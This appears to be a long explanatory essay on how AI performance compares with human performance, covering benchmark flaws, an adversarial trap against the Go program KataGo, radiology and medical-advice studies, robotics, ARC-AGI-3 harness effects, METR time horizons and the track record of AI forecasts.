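A model can also fit a test too closely without having seen any of its questions. On ImageNetV2, the networks that Shankar and colleagues tested lost 5 to 8 points, while each of the five people stayed within one point of their earlier score. *Are we done with ImageNet?* found that recent networks' gains were much smaller when people relabelled the images more carefully. Language models can have a similar problem. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem greatly changed models' scores.

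Testing models on new questions is the best way to address suspicions that they have already seen the answers. Organisers write new problems each year for the Mathematical Olympiad and the AtCoder finals, so memorising leaked solutions cannot explain the 2026 results there, though models may still benefit from having trained on many similar problems.

### Weak spots behind a high average

A machine can be better than people on average and still lose badly in particular situations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo superhuman.

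The adversary did not play Go well, and human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to set a trap:

1. It placed a small group of stones and let KataGo surround them.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounded the ring from outside.
4. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late, and lost the whole ring.

A person could copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

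Elo ratings cannot represent these results. KataGo beats the best people, the adversary beats KataGo, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Elo gives each player a single number, which ranks them all in one order, and any such order contradicts at least one of these results.

Defences have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trap, training it in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and using a different kind of neural network. Some protected against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. One adversary won 91% of its games against a version that KataGo's developers had trained on the trap. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original strategy.

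KataGo is still better than people at Go. In ordinary play, even the top-ranked human took a two-stone head start against it in a 2026 match. The adversary also had an advantage that no human opponent gets, because it could practise for as long as needed against an opponent that never changed. People may have weak spots that the same treatment would expose, but this can't be tested, because no champion could play millions of games without learning from any of them.

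How much such a weakness matters depends on whether anyone is trying to exploit it. Nobody searches for the conditions under which a weather forecasting program fails, but attackers do look for ways to get past a program that screens payments for fraud or protects a computer network. One reliable trick may be worth more to an attacker than the program's excellent average performance is to its owner.

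### Jobs that are larger than the test

Even a test without flaws covers only part of most jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab warns that benchmarks deliberately leave out ambiguity, social context, and long tasks that need many revisions. When the Lab announced that models had outperformed domain experts on technical questions, one reader objected that this clearly could not be true in every sense, because experts were still employable.

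Radiology is the best-known example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

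Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. If a machine took over all the image interpretation and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about $1/0.64 \approx 1.6$ times as many cases, so hospitals would still need about 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans.

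But employment is weak evidence of how well machines read scans. The number of scans can grow, and rules on licensing, liability and insurance can keep a doctor involved even if the program is more accurate. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. His forecast about the job was wrong, but whether the narrower claim about images holds depends on the program and the patients. Most of the seven eye-disease programs compared on American veterans did no better than human graders, which shows that good results in one clinic may not carry over to another.

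A machine may also fail when it has to work through a person. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

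| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% on average |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the knowledge, but participants often left out important details when describing the problem, and they did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. A medical exam cannot detect these failures, because it gives the model all the relevant facts in a clear paragraph.

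The study has two important limits. Its participants imagined the symptoms, and someone who is really ill might describe them more fully. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a higher exam score alone would not show that they are, since the models in the study already named a relevant condition almost every time they had the full description.

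The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring work directly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Common problems included unusable files, missing parts and poor quality.

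By then, models had already reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad and outscored experts on GPQA Diamond. The contrast shows how much better models did on tests than at paid work in 2025. It is a poor guide to the best models of August 2026, which are rated about level with skilled generalists at agentic work on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's newer scale.

The index also favours people because it includes only projects that a freelancer finished, which sets the human success rate at 100%. Real clients sometimes receive bad work or none at all, and a fair comparison would include those cases. The index also leaves out price. A client might accept a slightly worse video for a hundredth of the cost, so a machine could win the work without matching the person's quality.

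### What a sound comparison would need

To find out whether a language model gives patients better advice than its nurses do, a hospital should give both the same information. It should also give them the same time and reference materials, or clearly report any differences. For example, when Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with people at persuasion, they also tested the models at roughly human speed.

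The hospital would also have to say how many nurses it tested, and whether they were newly qualified, experienced or among the best in the country. Confirming a small lead for the model takes a large test. The person who labelled 1,500 ImageNet photographs had an error rate of 5.1%. Distinguishing that from a rate 0.16 points lower would have taken roughly 75,000 photographs, even ignoring the uncertainty in the network's own score. At the person's average pace of one photograph a minute, labelling that many would take more than 1,200 hours.

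The cases should be new, so the model cannot have seen them, and several specialists should check the answer key independently. They should check the questions the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong, because correcting the key only where the model seems wrong can raise its score but never lower it. Some cases should come from other hospitals, and some testers should look for questions that lead the model into serious errors. The results should list those errors separately, because an average gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed cold.

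Finally, the hospital should measure what happens to patients. It could randomly assign them to a nurse, the model, or a nurse who uses the model, and record how many got the care they needed and how many came to harm. This would capture misunderstandings like those in Bean and colleagues' study, and show whether the model is more useful as a replacement for the nurse or as an assistant. The trial might take a year or more, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

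## Which tasks have held out, and what do they have in common?

Computers beat people at arithmetic and chess long before they could reliably recognise a cup or pick one up. People call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers do worst at what comes most naturally to people. He argued that seeing and hearing feel easy only because large parts of the nervous system are devoted to them.

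Moravec put numbers on this in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), measuring computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He compared the retina with programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that it does the work of a 1,000-MIPS computer. He put people's ability to do general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. Most AI programs between 1960 and 1990 ran at about 1 MIPS, so by his estimates they had a million times the power a person brings to arithmetic but only a thousandth of the retina's.

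In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human skills as a landscape and computer ability as a rising flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, while the peaks included hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew this landscape for a book. According to his caption, reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, height represents how difficult a skill is for computers.

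Machines have not matched human skills in exactly the order this map suggests. Language models now beat elite debaters at changing opinions by text, which is at least part of social interaction, while robots still handle objects worse than people do. Moravec expected machines to match people at more common skills as general-purpose computers became more powerful than Deep Blue's special chips. They now do so in much of vision and language. But a single modern AI chip performs more operations per second than his estimate for the whole brain (100 million MIPS), so a shortage of computing power can't be the only reason some tasks have held out.

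### Robots in the home

In spring 2026, Stanford HAI contrasted an 89.4% success rate for robots on the RLBench benchmark with 12% on household tasks. The household figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which is a simulation like RLBench, although Stanford's summary describes its tasks as real. The benchmarks differ mainly in what the robot has to do. RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each. BEHAVIOR-1K consists of long household activities that people said in surveys they wanted robots to help with. The best team in its 2025 contest completed 12.4% of them, or about 26% with credit for partial success.

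Later in 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra did much better than specialised robot programs on several simulated benchmarks, without extra training for them. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) collects the results, including these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | Handling objects when the robot must remember earlier events | 92.1% | 60.8% |
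| RoboLab-120 | Tasks at a workbench | 74.8% | 51.0% |
| LADDER | Increasingly long tasks | 62.0% | At most 29.6% |
| RoboQuest | Exploring kitchens | 23.2% | Almost 0% |
| RobotWorld | Varied tasks, from workbenches to outdoors | 19.0% | – |

A general model can therefore beat programs built for the job, as the system reading predicts, but these results compare Astra only with other machines. The results are also preliminary. Most come from papers that appeared within two months of Astra's release, and Grid Robotics did not repeat the experiments. In several comparisons, Astra had information that the specialised programs lacked, such as a written recipe for the task.

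Many of the simulations also pause while the model computes its next action. Leading models take seconds to tens of seconds per decision, while people use touch to correct their grip within tens of milliseconds. When eight models were tested on difficult city routes, the share they completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7% if the simulated world kept moving, and collisions became 12 times as frequent. In one test with a real robot, tasks took about 100 times as long as they would take a person.

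Robots also have little data to learn from. Language models learn from decades of writing, but somebody has to operate a robot to produce most robot data. One well-known collection took 50 people twelve months and contains only about 350 hours of activity. Videos of people doing chores are much easier to collect, but they don't record how hard anyone pressed or gripped.

### Clocks and screens

Some tasks that don't involve robots have held out too. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model in the spring 2026 AI Index was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Models had already earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad.

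Clock reading should be easy to train, because a program can draw millions of clock faces and label each with the correct time, which provides both training data and a way to score answers. The models may have done badly because they are weak at judging exact positions in pictures, or because developers had little reason to train them on clocks. If the second explanation is right, scores should rise quickly once a developer trains a model on the task.

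Using a computer through its screen has also held out, though models have nearly caught up. On OSWorld, which sets tasks in ordinary computer programs, the best model score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, while people score about 72%. People typically need about two minutes for each task, so the tasks' length doesn't explain why they held out.

### Driving

Self-driving cars have advanced a lot since 2017, when Scott Alexander thought they had stalled. Stanford HAI reports that by late 2025 the American company Waymo was running about 2,500 driverless taxis and making about 450,000 trips a week in five cities. Its paid trips in California had grown from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up from 1.5 million rides in 2022.

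These figures show that the cars are good enough for a commercial service, but not that they are better than human drivers. A fair comparison would use crashes per mile on the same roads in similar weather. Stanford HAI describes the early safety records as promising, but notes that the services operate mostly where the weather is good and that people can take over remotely when necessary. Machines may therefore outperform human drivers in one city years before they do in another with snow and worse roads.

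AI is further along at driving than at housework, even though driving also happens in the physical world and mistakes can kill people. The difference is that a car has only a few controls and drives well by not touching things, while a household robot has to touch almost everything it works on and deal with cupboards that are all different.

### ARC-AGI-3, a holdout that moved

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by giving a program enough practice or building in enough knowledge. For example, MuZero's main version played each Atari game for the equivalent of more than ten years, while a person can learn the basics in minutes. Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines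 artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

ARC-AGI-3 tries to test this with unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

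Astra's score of 62.7% is based on how many actions it needed compared with a human baseline, not on the share of games it solved. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People can solve every game, but a typical person does not score 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% is for a different set of games, but it suggests that the model has passed the average person.

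OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra, which also comes from ARC Prize but under different conditions. The difference lies in the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI describes two ways in which the official harness made models forget:

- After each move, it discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
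- When the record of the game became too long, it dropped the oldest part.

The harness used for the 99.9% score keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long records instead of cutting them off. OpenAI had already shown that these two changes raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, while Astra scored 62.7% on that harness and 99.9% on a new one. Changing the harness therefore accounts for about 37 of the 92 points between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%, the two scores that many news reports compared, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the new harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

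The standard harness is right for comparing Astra with earlier models, because those models were tested under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the other harness to compare Astra with people, since a person playing a game remembers their plan from one move to the next. ARC Prize reports both scores, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

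With its memory intact, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This matters for Chollet's argument because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. But the baseline comes from members of the public, not expert puzzle solvers. The action count also leaves out Astra's training, which gave it far more experience than any person has. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

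AI scores on the benchmark rose from very low to about the human average in six months, so a very low score is weak evidence that a task will hold out for long.

### How long a task can a model do?

METR's measure of task length can be used to compare models' progress on very different kinds of work. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model may finish much faster.

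To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is two hours and $k$ is 1. The model then has a 50% chance at a two-hour task, an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task.

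METR mainly measures software and research tasks. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, one of its researchers compared horizons on these tasks with those in other areas (METR, 2026). Horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at perceiving what was on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, had a horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks, though the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

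The growth rates are much more alike than the levels. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other areas. For software, METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If computer use follows the same trend, the time it needs to close a 40-fold gap is

$$7 \times \log_2 40 \approx 37 \text{ months,}$$

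and a 100-fold gap would take about 47 months. At the faster rate since 2023, when the horizon doubled about every four months, the delay would be 21 to 27 months. So a task at which models look hopeless may be only two to four years behind one at which they do well. This applies to tasks on the same trend, and a horizon for one robot making coffee is not enough to establish a trend for housework.

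Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

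Tasks of similar length can also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length cannot explain this split. On another programming benchmark, OpenAI found no relationship between a task's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and the model's success rate. The METR researcher says he still doesn't know why.

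### Five features that might explain the pattern

Self-play in games depends on cheap repetition and automatic scoring, and both may help with other tasks too. Researchers have proposed three more features that make a task easier for machines to master:

- *Short tasks.* A person can finish in minutes or hours.
- *Complete information.* The machine starts with everything it needs to know.
- *No physical contact.* The machine doesn't have to handle objects.

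The AI researcher Jason Wei made the best-known argument for automatic scoring in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He points out that many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve, but checking the answer is quick. Some claims are easy to make but hard to check. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli makes people healthier would take years.

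According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He argues that a neural network learns most when it gets many clear signals in a short time. A task suits this training best when it meets five conditions: people agree on what a good answer is, and checks take seconds, can run on many answers at once, closely track the answers' quality, and show which of two answers is better. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five.

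A task can also become easier to check. Reading a program to see whether it works is slow, but once somebody has written good tests, a computer can check thousands of versions. Other checks are hard to speed up. A researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that confirming a new drug can take months or years of laboratory work.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a test that is hard to score rarely becomes a popular benchmark. If AI also did well at tasks that nobody can score, no benchmark would show it. Scores on automatically checked tasks may also overstate how well models do at real work because, as METR notes, any task a program can score can also serve as training material. In METR's own tests, performance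 dropped substantially when METR scored the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the tasks behind these trends leave out incomplete information, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others.

The table compares the five features with a selection of tasks. "Passed" means that machines have beaten at least the human tier in brackets.

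| Task | Status | Cheap repetition | Automatic scoring | Short | Complete information | No physical contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Passed (best human) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programming contests | Passed (best humans) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stratego | Passed (best human) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Probably passed (average person) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
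| Persuasion by text | Passed (experts) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forecasting | Passed (tier depends on the contest) | No | Only after a wait | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driving | Unclear, commercial service in some cities | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Using a computer by its screen | Slightly below people in early 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Reading clocks | Far below people in early 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
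| Freelance projects | Far below people in October 2025 | No | No | Often not | Mostly | Yes |
| Housework | Far below people | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Finding new drugs | Not passed | No | No | No | No | No |

Machines don't need complete information to succeed at a task. Four of the six tasks they have passed lack it, including Stratego, where the opponent's pieces are hidden. Machines can still fail at short tasks such as housework, most of which takes a person only minutes.

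Physical contact fits the pattern best, because none of the six tasks requires it, but the table includes only two tasks that do. Robots can already handle objects, but they have the most difficulty when their surroundings vary. Ordinary factory robots run a fixed program, which works as long as nothing around them changes. Even a human-shaped robot loaded more than 90,000 parts during eleven months at a BMW plant.

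Clock reading has all five features, yet models were still far behind people at it. This is consistent with Wei's claim, since he says that AI will solve such tasks, not that it already has. But it shows that the features alone can't predict the order in which AI solves tasks, because the order also depends on what developers choose to train on.

Persuasion and forecasting are a bigger problem for the explanation, because machines have passed people at both even though success at either is hard to check. Finding out whether an argument persuades someone takes a conversation with a real person, and people may disagree about what counts as success. A forecast may take months to check. The persuasion models received only written instructions for the task, so they did not need millions of practice conversations scored by a program.

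The likely reason is that language models had already learned much of what they needed from text, which is full of arguments, news and analysis. Developers can also avoid waiting for forecasts to be resolved by testing a model on past events that happened after its training text ends. Easy repetition and automatic scoring are therefore important when a machine has to learn through practice, but less so when people have already written down much of what it needs to know.

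This broader explanation fits the table better, but it is harder to prove wrong, since almost any task done on a computer involves either practice or text. Its clearest predictions are about the remaining tasks. Clock reading should improve quickly once developers train for it. Housework should take longer, because simulators are still poor at some kinds of contact and few recordings include touch. Physical skills can come quickly where simulators are accurate. For example, a four-legged robot learned to walk on uneven ground in about twenty minutes, with thousands of simulated robots practising at once. If robots became good at housework without better simulators or much more data about touch, the explanation would be wrong.

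## How well does the record so far predict the next task?

Many people expect machines to overtake us at the remaining tasks because they have already done so at many others. The argument has three steps:

1. Machines have passed strong human performers at many tasks.
2. The next task resembles those tasks.
3. Machines will therefore probably pass people at the next task too.

The best-known objection dates from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI optimists of a "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used the phrase for the assumption that early programs lie on a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

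Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that people still make this mistake. Commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described Watson as a first step into a new era of computing. Like Dreyfus, she thinks they overlooked the obstacle of common sense.

The objection is strong against the claim that winning at chess brings machines closer to general intelligence. It is weaker against the three-step argument, which is only about the next task. A monkey that has climbed thirty trees will probably manage another of about the same height. The disagreement is therefore about step 2, whether the next task is similar in difficulty to the earlier ones or far harder.

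It is hard to tell in advance which tasks AI will master next. In 2021 Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out much harder to build than people expected. Five years later, language models were beating elite debaters in text conversations and driverless taxis were operating in several cities, but robots still failed at most household tasks.

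### Counting the tasks that machines have not passed

Step 1 also has a problem, because a list of victories leaves out every task at which machines have not yet won. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much this matters. Suppose each task has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

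$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose machines have passed people at 30 of 100 tasks. Someone who sees only the victories counts 30 successes in 30 attempts, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success at the next task at $31/32$, or about 97%. Counting all 100 tasks lowers the estimate to $31/102$, or about 30%.

MuZero outscored the human tester on 51 of the 57 Atari games in the full set, so the rule gives a probability of $52/59$, or about 88%, that it would do so on another game of the same kind. The rule gives no reason to expect 88% for a task that isn't an Atari game.

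The 30% in the invented case is not a good forecast either, because it treats the other 70 tasks as failures when machines may not have passed people at them yet. It also ignores changes in the rate over time. Suppose machines passed people at 10 of the 100 tasks over twenty years, then at 20 of the remaining 90 (22%) in the next five. If that faster rate continued, machines would have about a $1 - (70/90)^4 \approx 63\%$ chance of passing people at each remaining task within the next twenty years. At the older rate, the chance would be only 10%.

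Even the 63% figure assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder than the ones machines have already passed. Developers probably solved many of the easier tasks first, which would make the figure too high, although it would be too low if progress sped up.

### What happened to thousands of benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* is a more complete record of AI progress than most. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more points in time. Researchers proposed many of the others but hardly used them.

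The study then sorted the record scores over time by the shape of their curves. This required at least five successive records over at least a year, which only 654 benchmarks had. Some benchmarks measure performance in several ways, so there were 1,079 curves:

- 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

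These figures are not a success rate, since a curve may level off when methods stop improving, when researchers lose interest, or when there is almost nothing left to gain. The study also compared each score with the best result so far, not with human performance, so a steep curve could still end far below human level.

The data are also incomplete. They came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and the researchers estimated that it held only about a third of the record-setting ones. Some benchmarks that look abandoned may have later scores that weren't on the site.

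The 22% of curves that rose after a long flat period are the most useful for forecasting because they show that sudden jumps like the one on ARC-AGI-3 are fairly common. The researchers found no clear pattern that would have predicted when a jump was coming.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a newer study, found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated. But it mostly covers popular tests. For example, of the 190 benchmarks it found in AI companies' reports, it considered only those that appeared in at least five reports. We can therefore infer little from its result about tests that nobody adopted.

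Many tasks never become benchmarks. Before the larger study, its team compared the help clinicians wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks. Documentation and administrative work were among the most urgent needs, and no benchmark covered them. Even a complete list of benchmarks would therefore leave out some of the tasks people most want AI to do.

### Checking old forecasts

Another way to test the argument is to compare past predictions with what happened. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon had no series of ratings to extrapolate from. If a program rated 800 in 1957 had improved by 43 Elo points a year, the average pace programs later achieved, it would have reached only about 1,230 by 1967, still below an average player.

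Mitchell collects more predictions of this kind. In 1960 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

Sceptics have been wrong too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) says Dreyfus argued that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played ping-pong. Papert was one of Dreyfus's fiercest critics, so this summary may not be entirely fair.

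Surveys are better evidence than remarks by famous people, because many researchers answer the same questions. AI Impacts has run four rounds of its survey of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

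In 2016 the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Language models could write good school essays by about 2023, but at the end of 2025 it was still unclear whether machines drove better than people. The gap between the two tasks is already longer than the forecast gap of about a year.

Similarly, DailyAI reports that respondents in the 2023 round expected AI to take longer to achieve both electrical wiring installation and mathematical problem-solving than most other tasks. Within three years, models had gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, but robots still had trouble handling ordinary household objects.

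The researchers' forecasts for software were better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. By late 2025 the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, so both were probably feasible by then.

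All four rounds also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance:

| Survey round | Year |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but the forecast date moved 19 years closer in eight years. Changes in wording are unlikely to explain the shift up to 2023, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all the questions were the same as in the earlier rounds. Researchers seem to have concluded that their field had been too cautious. But when *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, their date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, even though they now expected several near-term milestones sooner. The group was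 small, so the later date could be due to chance.

The date also depends heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098, which is 56 years later. Yet if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job soon afterwards. A date this sensitive to wording is not much use for planning. The sample was also limited, since only 10% of the people invited replied and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

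Forecasters have also underestimated AI recently. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panel expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but a model reached 33%. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters said in summer 2026 that AI had a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI has since claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

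| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 | Too early |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a person can | By 1980 | Not yet | Too early |
| Shannon, 1961: robots close to those in science fiction | By 1976 | Not yet | Too early |
| *Business Insider*, 2016: 10 million self-driving cars | By 2020 | A few thousand driverless taxis by 2025 | Too early |
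| Dreyfus, 1967: an arm fast enough for ping-pong | Not reasonable to expect | Robots have played it | Too sceptical |
| Survey, 2016: high-school essays | 2026 | About 2023 | Too late |
| Panel, 2026: hard programming problems | 14% | 33% | Too low |
| Forecasters, 2026: a Millennium Problem within the year | 5% chance | OpenAI has claimed a result | Probably too low |

Four of these forecasts expected too much of AI and four expected too little. The even split is uninformative because people remember and repeat the forecasts that were most wrong, but the errors differ by kind of task. The forecasts that expected too much were mostly about physical work or whole jobs, as was Hinton's about radiologists. The recent ones that expected too little were all about writing, programming or mathematics.

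The last three cautious forecasts are also not independent, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. A well-calibrated forecaster is still wrong about one in twenty of the events they consider 95% certain, and if the models of 2026 were better than expected in general, forecasters would be wrong about many tests at once. Alexander notes that some experts therefore count the misses since 2022 as one large error rather than many separate ones.

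### Forecasting as a live test

Machines have been catching up with people at forecasting, and several groups predicted when machines would match human forecasters. That makes forecasting an unusually good test of such predictions.

The main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI points out that its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. Some of the questions, called dataset questions, are generated from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest, called market questions, come from prediction markets and similar platforms and often concern one-off events such as elections.

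The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gives an event and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

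For a while, machines seemed to be falling behind. The forecasting platform Metaculus held quarterly contests between AI systems and its Pro Forecasters, a selected group of people with strong records. Negative scores mean that the AI systems did worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives these results:

| Quarter | AI systems against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
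| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

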